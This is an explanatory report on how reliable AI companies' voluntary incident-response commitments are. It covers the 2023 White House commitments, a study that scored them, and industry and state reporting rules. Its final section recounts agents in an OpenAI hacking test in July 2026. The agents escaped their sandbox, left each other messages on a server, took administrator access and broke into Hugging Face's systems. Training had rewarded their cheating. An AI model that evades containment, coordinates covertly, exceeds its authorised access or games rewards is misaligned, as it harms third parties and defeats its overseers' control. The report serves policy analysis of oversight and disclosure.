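# Voluntary commitments by AI companies on incident response, and how reliable they are without legal force

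## What companies promise to do about AI incidents, and how a promise differs from a legal duty

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023 they have promised to test their models, report problems, stop dangerous work and allow outside checks. These promises are voluntary commitments, which no statute obliges a company to make or keep. A statutory duty comes from legislation, and an authority can enforce it. The practical question is whether a company will keep its promises when its AI system does damage and no law compels it to act.

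In the United States, much still depends on companies' voluntary promises. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no federal law aimed at companies like OpenAI and no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Narrower rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and all fifty states have laws on breaches of personal data. But a company that sees something alarming in its own tests, with no data breach and no loss to investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to tell the public. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey from late 2026, described several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require audits and incident reports, but none had become law. California and New York have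 passed their own laws.

### What counts as an incident

An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its developer or user authorised. Official definitions tend to cover only one of these. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines incidents by harm. Its 2024 definition, which the research blog beSpacific reproduces, covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also defines incidents by their effects.

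*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents, which are AI systems that can use software tools and take actions by themselves towards a goal. It defines a "control incident" as one or more agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits the operator set to define the task or to keep humans in charge. (The full term is "SI control incident", because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".) An event can be a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the company. If an attacker steers the agent, for example by planting instructions in a web page that it reads, the guidance treats the action as instructed and does not count it as a control incident in its own right. The guidance also defines a near-miss as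 an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Control incidents and harms can occur separately. An agent that slips out of its test environment but changes nothing has caused a control incident and none of the harms on the OECD's list. A chatbot that follows its instructions but tells a patient the wrong dose has caused harm without a control incident. So a company that promises to "report incidents" without defining the term can decide later what it covers. Laws cover a narrower set of events, with California requiring reports only of "critical safety incidents" and the European Union only of "serious incidents". The severity or type of event at which a duty to report begins is called the reporting threshold. Below it, a company's promise may be the only commitment to report.

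### The six steps of incident response

Incident response means detecting an incident, containing it, notifying others, cleaning up, investigating, and disclosing what happened. These steps overlap in practice, and poor preparation weakens all of them.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests an agent on a purchasing exercise in what the whole team believes is a sealed simulation. A misconfigured machine gives the agent internet access. The agent finds the real server of a company that supplies hospitals with dialysis equipment, logs in with a password left in public code, changes some delivery dates and copies a customer list.

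The developer first has to notice the intrusion. According to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary of the federal guidance in National Law Review, the agencies advise companies to monitor the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the machine it runs on and the network. They also advise planting decoys that trigger an alert when an agent goes where it shouldn't. In this case, an alert about a connection to an unfamiliar address would be enough. If nobody reads the alert, the other steps begin only if the supplier finds the intruder first and knows whom to call.

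Containing the agent means ending the run, pausing similar agents and cancelling any credentials they used. This is harder than unplugging an infected computer because an agent may have access to several connected services. Isolating one machine may therefore not stop it, as participants in a federal workshop warned in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, adds that existing response frameworks work poorly for systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe, and that a company may misjudge how far the damage spread or shut down far more than it needs to. In the invented case, the developer can stop the agent but cannot change the supplier's password.

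That is one reason for the next step, which is to notify the affected party or an authority of what happened. The developer calls the supplier and hands over the times, the actions and the relevant transcripts. The agencies also advise notifying third parties whose systems the agent exploited on the way to its target. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga, who has a product to sell, points out that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, so the victim's evidence can be lost before the developer calls.

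Clean-up means undoing the damage and compensating those it hurt. The supplier restores the delivery dates, changes its passwords and searches for anything the agent left behind, such as a hidden way back in. The developer deletes the customer list. Somebody also has to pay for the supplier's week of work and compensate any clinic that ran short of equipment. The ten practices, as National Law Review summarises them, include rebuilding compromised systems and removing backdoors, but not compensation.

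The developer investigates why the incident happened and whether it had happened before. It preserves the model's weights (the numerical values from training), the logs and a record of the actions its controls blocked, then reconstructs the run. Logs matter more than in ordinary computing because an AI system may behave differently under the same conditions. Suppose the team finds a faulty network rule and two earlier runs that reached the same server. Before the team restarts any agent, the agencies would have it check that the repaired controls would have caught the original incident, for instance by replaying it.

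Public disclosure comes last in the list but need not happen last. The agencies advise sharing details, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company can also notify an affected customer without disclosing the incident publicly. The dialysis supplier could be fully informed while its competitors, whose passwords are in the same public code, remain unaware of the incident.

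### What makes a promise dependable

A company can promise all six steps without committing itself to take any of them at a particular time. To bind the company to act, a commitment needs a precise trigger, a deadline, a named recipient, someone able to check compliance, and a consequence for failure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has all five, at least on paper.

The New York law's reporting period starts when a developer determines that a "critical safety incident" has occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. But the period starts only once the developer has that knowledge, so a developer whose monitors miss the break-in at the dialysis supplier for two months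 is not yet late.

The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days. In the 2023 White House commitments, which OpenAI republished, the companies undertook only to "work toward information sharing" about dangerous capabilities. The commitments set no date and no triggering event, so nobody could say on a given day that a company had broken this promise.

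In New York, companies report to DIGIT, a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, and in the 24-hour cases to a competent authority such as the police. The 2023 text has companies share information through "a forum or mechanism". However, a report to DIGIT would not by itself inform the dialysis supplier.

Checking a company's conduct requires somebody with access or information that the company does not control. Members of the public will be able to report suspected incidents to DIGIT, so the office need not wait for the company's own account. In a voluntary scheme, an independent evaluator can provide this check by testing the developer's models or examining its conduct. The value of that check depends largely on who picks the evaluator and what it may see. The White House Accord of September 2026 commits each signatory to work with an external auditor or evaluator,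 but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common auditor or single testing method.

Finally, breaking a legal duty can bring a penalty. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom even the larger fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. The money alone is unlikely to deter such a company, though a public finding that it broke the law might.

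Companies take on obligations of four kinds, and the five features look different in each.

| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Who can check | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pledge | The company's own judgement | Usually none | Often unnamed | Whoever the company lets in | Bad publicity |
| Contract | The event that the clause describes | Whatever the parties agree | The other party | The other party, if it has audit rights | Damages, or loss of the customer |
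| Pledge tied to a statute | The company's own published text, on subjects that the law lists | Partly the company's choice | The public and a regulator | A regulator, who compares conduct with the text | A fine |
| Plain statutory duty | An event that the law defines | Fixed: 72 hours in New York | A named office | A regulator | A fine |

Contracts look strong in the table, and a business that buys an AI agent can insist on prompt notice. Participants at the federal workshop called for such terms. But the dialysis supplier has no contract with the developer because it bought nothing. Its position is common. By the Mitiga executive's count, about half of the incidents that four large developers disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, and none of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time.

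The least familiar kind of pledge is tied to a statute. Under the RAISE Act, large developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and, in the words of National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, "maintain an implemented framework". The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, including incident response, and the company writes the content. The state can then hold the company to its own words, which gives the company a reason to keep them vague, since a vague framework leaves a regulator little to enforce.

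The main instruments, in order of date, are these:

- July 2023, White House commitments: leading US developers promise testing, information sharing and public reports on their models.
- May 2024, Seoul commitments: developers from several countries promise to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.
- July 2025, EU code of practice: a voluntary code through which developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act.
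- January 2026, SB 53 in force: a California statute that obliges frontier developers to report critical safety incidents.
- September 2026, White House Accord: six companies promise four layers of internal controls and audits.

### The case for each

Supporters of voluntary action can argue that it is faster than legislation. The three federal agencies published their practices on 16 October 2026, about three months after OpenAI said that its agents had compromised the AI company Hugging Face, while Congress had yet to pass its bills. Voluntary rules are also easier to revise. The agencies expect new techniques to keep changing the details, and they left a common severity scale for later work. A legislature that set one now would probably have to revise it soon. Voluntary commitments can also lead to law. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulations covered substantially the same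 issues, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the Accord's signatories as writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Even without a statute, the lawyers in National Law Review expect the federal practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. State laws deal mostly with reports and published documents, and leave the technical work of stopping a runaway agent to developers.

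Legal duties can bind companies that make no voluntary promises. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting in September, but neither signed the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Laws are also harder to undo, since a company can rewrite a pledge on its own website in an afternoon, whereas repealing a law takes a public vote. Without a reporting duty, each company decides alone whether to publish its own failures. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next accident. Companies therefore have a reason to write less or stay silent, and a reporting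 duty prevents only the silence. OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that they would welcome mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. It is easy to support a law that does not yet exist, but OpenAI's Jason Kwon gave a serious reason for doing so. He said society's representatives should make more of these decisions, "so we are not making all these decisions".

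## The 2023 White House commitments and the study that scored them

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly made promises to the White House about AI safety. Eight more companies signed that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple signed in July 2024. The three-page text contains eight commitments. Four relate to incidents, though the word "incident" does not appear in the text.

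### What the companies promised

The first relevant promise is to carry out "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, so that its makers learn what it can do before an attack or accident happens. The companies agreed to pay particular attention to a model's hacking abilities, what it can do with tools, and whether it can copy itself.

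The information-sharing commitment covers risks to trust and safety, "dangerous or emergent capabilities", and attempts to get around safeguards. It does not list incidents. A developer whose agent broke into a hospital supplier could tell its rivals that the model had turned out to be good at hacking, leave out the break-in, and still have kept its word.

For third-party reporting, companies reward outsiders who find flaws, usually through a "bug bounty" programme that pays for each valid report. This brings information into the company but doesn't require it to share what it learns with anyone else.

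Of the commitments, public reporting comes closest to disclosing incidents. Companies agreed to publish a report for "all new significant model public releases within scope", including the results of safety evaluations and adversarial tests. But this applies only to releases, so companies need not update a report when a model later causes damage, or write one about a model that shows problems in testing and is never released. No commitment covers containing an incident, notifying victims or paying for the clean-up.

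The scope is narrower still where the July text mentions particular models. There it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, these commitments cover almost every flagship model of 2026. If it means the date of each model's release, they cover a model only if it is more powerful than every rival then available. For the companies that signed in September, the comparison was with each company's own most advanced model at the time.

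The commitments were to lapse once comparable regulation was in place, but it is unclear from the text who decides when that has happened or whether one state's law would be enough. A company could argue that New York's RAISE Act had released it, and nobody is responsible for settling the dispute.

### From eight promises to 30 questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed whether the 16 signatories had kept their promises. The commitments included no test for this, so they created one. They divided the eight commitments into 30 verbatim passages and turned each into a yes/no question. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three questions: whether the company tests its models internally, whether it runs organised tests with outside experts, and whether the tests cover every risk on the White House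 list.

They then collected documents that each company had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies. They used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find further documents, which they read themselves. For questions about a specific model, they looked at the company's flagship at that date. A company scored 1 on a question if its documents were enough to show that it had done what the question asked about, and 0 if they were not or if there were none.

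Two of the researchers independently marked all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the others by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous because two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Correcting for that gives a score of roughly 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, and they are probably right.

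A company's score is the number of 1s divided by 30. OpenAI, which came top, shows how it works.

| Commitment | Questions | OpenAI's points | Average, all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 2 | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 4 | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | 64% |
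| Research on societal risks | 4 | 3 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 35% |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 53% |

OpenAI scored 25 out of 30, or 83.3%. It lost one point because the researchers found no evidence of a programme to detect insider threats (employees who might steal or leak a model), and another because its policies listed forbidden uses of its models but not appropriate ones. It lost the other three for giving an incomplete account of its model's limitations, not mentioning an empowered trust and safety team, and having a public education fund that the researchers thought too narrow.

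Every question has the same weight, so commitments with more questions count for more. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points and third-party reporting for two. If the eight commitments had equal weight, OpenAI would score 85% and the average company 49%.

### What the scores show

Wang and colleagues give the average score as 52% on the conference's website and as 53% or 54% in other versions of the abstract. The points in the full table add up to 256 out of 480, or 53.3%. These discrepancies are too small to matter. Scores varied much more between companies, from 83.3% for OpenAI to 13.3% for Apple, which earned four points and had signed most recently. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%.

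The weakest area was the security of model weights. The headline result is an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. In the full table, the average is 23%, with ten companies at zero, because Palantir gets all three points by default for not developing frontier models. Changing Palantir's score to zero gives the headline figures. No company that develops frontier models got full marks.

The 16 companies averaged 34% on third-party reporting, and eight scored zero. It is surprising that so many disclosed nothing, since a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it. But the rubric is stricter than the commitment. The 2023 text lets a company either set up new bounties or include its AI systems in an existing programme. The study scored these as two separate questions, so Google, Meta and Amazon, which each did one of the two, received 50% for a commitment they had arguably met in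 full. If either route is enough, eight companies comply and the average rises to 50%.

All 16 companies earned the information-sharing point for joining a forum, because they all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a federal agency had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with a government, because both had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Such sharing is the part of the 2023 text that most resembles reporting a problem to an authority, and the other 14 companies had published nothing to show that they did it.

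Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded and that Amazon and Meta later joined, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. These comparisons largely overlap, because the July group consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored 36.7%, below the September average. Signing early doesn't seem to have raised scores much by itself. More likely, the largest developers scored higher because they already had safety staff and a habit of publishing long reports about their models, and the study can't separate that from any effect of the commitments.

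### What a published document can prove

A company that keeps its promises but publishes nothing scores badly under this method. IBM received zero for the security of its model weights because it did not clearly state that it used security protections when training its own models. It probably does use them, since it sells security services to other businesses. Google lost a point because it had disclosed nothing about the security of the weights of Gemini, its flagship model.

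Wang and colleagues accept that this can happen. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. They defend relying on companies' own disclosures because the promises were public and prominent, and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. This method also lets each company control its score, which the researchers consider fairer than using leaks or press reports. They reject the objection that secrecy protects security. They argue that for every question about model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

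The argument is convincing for bug bounties and public reports, which are meant to be public. It is weaker for confidential briefings to governments, which a company may have no right to reveal. But someone deciding whether to rely on a promise can't tell an undisclosed effort from no effort, and this seems to me the best reason for giving a score of zero when a company discloses nothing.

The opposite error, a high score for a policy that a company ignores, is harder to spot. Anthropic earned its point for insider threats because its published safety policy indicated that such a programme existed. The press had already reported a more serious case at OpenAI. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the commitments, reported that the Washington Post had found that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week, and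 that a whistleblower said "We basically failed at the process." The study excluded press reports, so this could not count against OpenAI, which received full marks for red-teaming based on the report that accompanied a later model, o1.

The two sources also disagree about whether OpenAI's bug bounty covered problems with its models. Transformer reported that it did not. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for third-party reporting and said it had extended the bounty to model issues, citing a 2023 document that predates Transformer's article. Transformer or Wang and colleagues misread the programme's terms, or the terms were less clear than either assumed.

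Some of the scoring is lenient in other ways. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming only because they took part in one shared exercise, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Salesforce had commissioned two external exercises but received no point because it had published too little about them. Eight companies that make no image or audio models each got all four points for marking AI-made content. Without those 32 automatic points and Palantir's three, the average falls to about 50%.

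A score therefore measures the share of promises for which a company had published evidence. It is a poor guide to what the company would do during an incident. Even a perfect score on the four relevant commitments would show only that the company had tested its models, joined a forum, offered bounties and written reports.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The promise to share information led to a working arrangement, but later than the scores imply. The study gave all six Forum members two points each for sharing information through the Forum, based on evidence up to December 2024. The members signed their agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities only in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They may have shared information informally before then,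 but the Forum says it had been working with members' experts and lawyers for the previous year to define what such sharing would cover.

The agreement covers three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards; threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission; and "capabilities of concern", including help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and autonomous action. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as improving evaluations or preparing response plans. The Forum built legal and technical protections because competitors who exchange confidential information risk breaking antitrust law.

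There is no public sign that the channel carried incident reports in 2025 or the first half of 2026. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols as examples of shared material. It treats incident reporting as a separate pathway that is still emerging. In April, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. This threatens their revenue as well as security, so they need little persuading to share information about it.

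The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) explains why the Forum keeps incident reporting separate from information sharing. It defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a government body after a defined event, usually required by law, and describes information sharing as continuous, multidirectional and dependent on trust. The Forum argues that companies would share less if taking part in a sharing channel could trigger a duty to report. It also thinks that near-misses and other minor events belong in voluntary channels, since a flood of trivial reports would make the serious ones harder to find.

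This is a reasonable argument for having a private channel, but a much weaker one for having only a private channel. People who have run confidential reporting schemes in other industries would recognise the worry about penalties. The 2023 promise named governments alongside companies, but as of May 2026 only members took part and the Forum was still exploring sharing with governments. A member could probably use the channel to report a break-in by its own agent, since hacking and autonomy are both on the list. But the victim would not receive the report unless it was also a member, and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, was not one of the six members.

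Outsiders can't check how the arrangement works either. One participant in an online discussion, writing in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, noted that the full agreement is not public, so it is unclear how the Forum would enforce it, if at all. The writer was still glad the Forum existed, and thought a private channel might persuade cautious company lawyers to release sensitive safety research to other developers.

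### The commitments as a prototype for law

The text of the commitments describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and companies and officials never presented them as a finished system of regulation. When OpenAI published them, its vice-president for global affairs, Anna Makanju, said they contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the discussion of new laws. President Biden called them "real" and "concrete". A year later Shannon Kellogg, a vice-president of public policy at Amazon, said they had served as a foundation for the company's work with policymakers in the US and abroad. Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step and let policymakers see how possible rules worked in practice.

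That defence has some merit. Red-teaming and publishing model reports were easier to write into later rules once large companies were already doing them, and developers made similar promises at Seoul in 2024. Wang and colleagues also found that the White House had learned from experience by 2024, when it secured commitments on image-based sexual abuse that gave different companies different tasks.

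The 2023 commitments came with no monitoring, which limits their usefulness as a prototype. Several companies published reports on their own compliance, but the researchers did not always accept them. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the promise on information sharing by publishing documents about its models, which anyone could already read. Anthropic did better, with a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the action it has taken. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would satisfy it, fit the signatory's business, and require a public progress report, perhaps six months after signing.

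The prototype offered little to build on for incidents, since it set no deadline and no triggering event. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely and that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

Wang and colleagues describe their study as a one-off, unlike the indices that score the same companies regularly. They released their search scripts and sources so that another team could repeat the study, but it is unclear whether anyone has. Their scores stop at the end of 2024, before the Forum's agreement and the break-ins of 2026.

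## OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can attack software, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities. The agents escaped their test environment and reached the internet by exploiting flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software. They then used login credentials that people had left exposed online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run commands on 41 of its production machines, collect more credentials and download four private code repositories.

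This was the kind of test OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would run on its models' hacking abilities. But the 2023 text has no instructions for a test that goes wrong, and almost everything OpenAI did next was its own choice.

### The dates

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on OpenAI's software server. Others soon find it and add their own. |
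| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet. At about this time an OpenAI team notices the messages and the forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server. An alert the next day leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue. |
| 4–7 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic. OpenAI discovers the administrator access, rebuilds the server and restarts its hacking tests. |
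| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent attacked it. It does not know whose. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data. |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests. |
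| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges its role publicly. |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research. |
| 5 August | OpenAI presents further details at Black Hat, a security conference. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and the outside investigators publish theirs. |

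### Detection

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem three times before the attack. In late May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, the staff on call worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, another investigation found that agents had created their own lasting account with control of the server. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered.

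Separate groups each had information that would have helped the others. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) described this information as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on, and OpenAI largely agrees. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, it wrote that they "should" have.

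By 19 July the agents were attacking OpenAI's own cloud systems. Their unusual activity there, not the Hugging Face break-in, set off the monitoring tool that raised that day's alert. Hugging Face had already found the intruder and locked it out, at least six days ahead of OpenAI.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and looks for signs of misconduct. It used this software on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about attacking a third party. But OpenAI refined its monitoring methods using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is probably too optimistic.

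In the 2023 commitments, companies did not promise to monitor their tests or stop suspicious ones. A reporting law would not have made OpenAI notice the agents sooner, but it might have given the on-call staff a reason to escalate the matter on 27 June.

### Containment

OpenAI's first attempt at containment failed quickly. On 5 and 6 July it took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used to gain control and rebuilt the server. Testing resumed on 7 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) dates the earliest runs in its data to about 21:00 UTC that evening. According to OpenAI, an agent had reached the internet by 00:06.

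The federal guidance of October 2026 advises replaying the original incident before restarting. That might not have helped here, because the agents got out through a different flaw that nobody knew about. Understanding the message board would have helped more, because OpenAI would have learned that the agents passed on what they found.

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

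The second attempt at containment began with the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five hours later. In that time, agents read 956 entries in the company's store of passwords and keys and created an administrator account. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test altogether, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 message areas and cut most of the research environment's network access.

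OpenAI took longer to shut down the model mainly responsible, a research model it never intended to release. By 23 July the company thought it had shut down everything that used this family of models. On 25 July it stopped all remaining training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family. OpenAI also paused some training of newer models.

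Neither the 2023 commitments nor the state reporting laws set a time limit for stopping an agent, so OpenAI could have taken another week without breaking either.

### Notification

OpenAI notified Hugging Face promptly once it knew what had happened. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in somebody else's account on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's software server. The companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event, and that day OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were likely involved.

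No law appears to have required that call. OpenAI was privately held, so the federal disclosure rule for listed companies did not apply. State laws on personal data breaches generally put the duty to notify on whoever holds the data, in this case Hugging Face. California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in, though the state's attorney general opened an inquiry.

The 72-hour limit in New York's RAISE Act would have applied if the law had been in force and the break-in had counted as a critical safety incident. OpenAI went public on 21 July, which would have met a deadline counted from 20 July but missed by weeks one counted from 27 June, when its staff knew that agents were using the server to move through the network. The argument would be about whether the staff on call knew enough by then to start the 72 hours.

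OpenAI's other notifications are less clear. It told JFrog, which makes the server software, about one flaw on 6 July and later worked with it to reproduce the remaining flaws and check the repairs. Agents had also taken over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on Modal's service. They had stored stolen data in an account on a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". Modal confirmed that the attack had not compromised its platform, so it clearly heard from OpenAI at some point. The technical report gives no date for OpenAI notifying Modal's customer or the owner of the account.

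It also does not mention any warning to Hugging Face in May. On 26 May, agents used six exposed Hugging Face login tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a relay to reach the internet. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack. It is unclear whether the team that noticed forbidden internet access in May knew that Hugging Face was involved. A duty to notify third parties of unauthorised access might have led somebody to find out.

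### Clean-up and compensation

OpenAI says it rebuilt the compromised cluster of machines, its database and its storage, and removed the footholds that agents had left behind. It also says it preserved and then removed the files that agents had stored publicly with Organization 1. By its account, its joint work with Hugging Face consisted mainly of comparing evidence and replacing credentials. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI also worked with the security firm CrowdStrike, and that outside forensic specialists supported Hugging Face.

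Agents copied a 731-megabyte private file from a Hugging Face user's account into OpenAI's research environment, and put rows from private datasets into public ones. OpenAI does not say whether it deleted its copy of the file, or whether anybody told the data's owners.

Neither of OpenAI's publications of 26 August mentions compensation. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack, replace credentials across its systems and pay for specialists, much of it before it knew who was responsible. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On the day OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said, "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and that questions about liability were likely.

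The 2023 commitments do not cover paying victims, and reporting laws would not have changed that. Hugging Face would have to negotiate a settlement or sue for compensation. As OpenAI's supplier, it at least had a business relationship to use in negotiations, unlike the hypothetical dialysis company.

### Investigation and disclosure

OpenAI investigated both the agents' conduct and the training that preceded it. The company used AI to review millions of past runs and found that cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and serious unauthorised communication had increased during training that contributed to the model. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. One agent received a positive score for copying the answer to an exercise from a place it should not have been able to reach. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of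 alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends) as of security.

The report also contains new promises. Staff are expected to pause an activity if an automated alert signals serious misconduct and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, staff did the opposite, confirming that something odd was happening and letting the test continue. The rule has a trigger and a deadline, but only OpenAI can check whether staff follow it. The promise on notifying victims is much weaker, because OpenAI says only that it will clarify who decides on "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". It sets no deadline and does not define "appropriate".

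Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, on 16 July. It described an attack by an autonomous agent and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), explained how the intrusion began with a malicious dataset. OpenAI issued its statement five days later. By 29 July, as Fortune (2026) reported, Hugging Face had published a detailed technical account of the attack, four weeks before OpenAI did.

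OpenAI's disclosure was legally voluntary, but the company had little to gain by delaying it. By 20 July the attack was public and Hugging Face's evidence included the address of OpenAI's server, so saying nothing would have been risky. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have disclosed the incident if Hugging Face had stayed silent.

The August report is better evidence of good faith. It disclosed that OpenAI's staff had noticed agents on the internet in May and had declined to stop the run on 27 June, which Hugging Face could not have discovered. It also disclosed that agents had taken administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own cloud, which Hugging Face would probably never have learned. OpenAI published this even though its 2023 promise of public reports did not cover an unreleased research model and the details could help someone suing the company.

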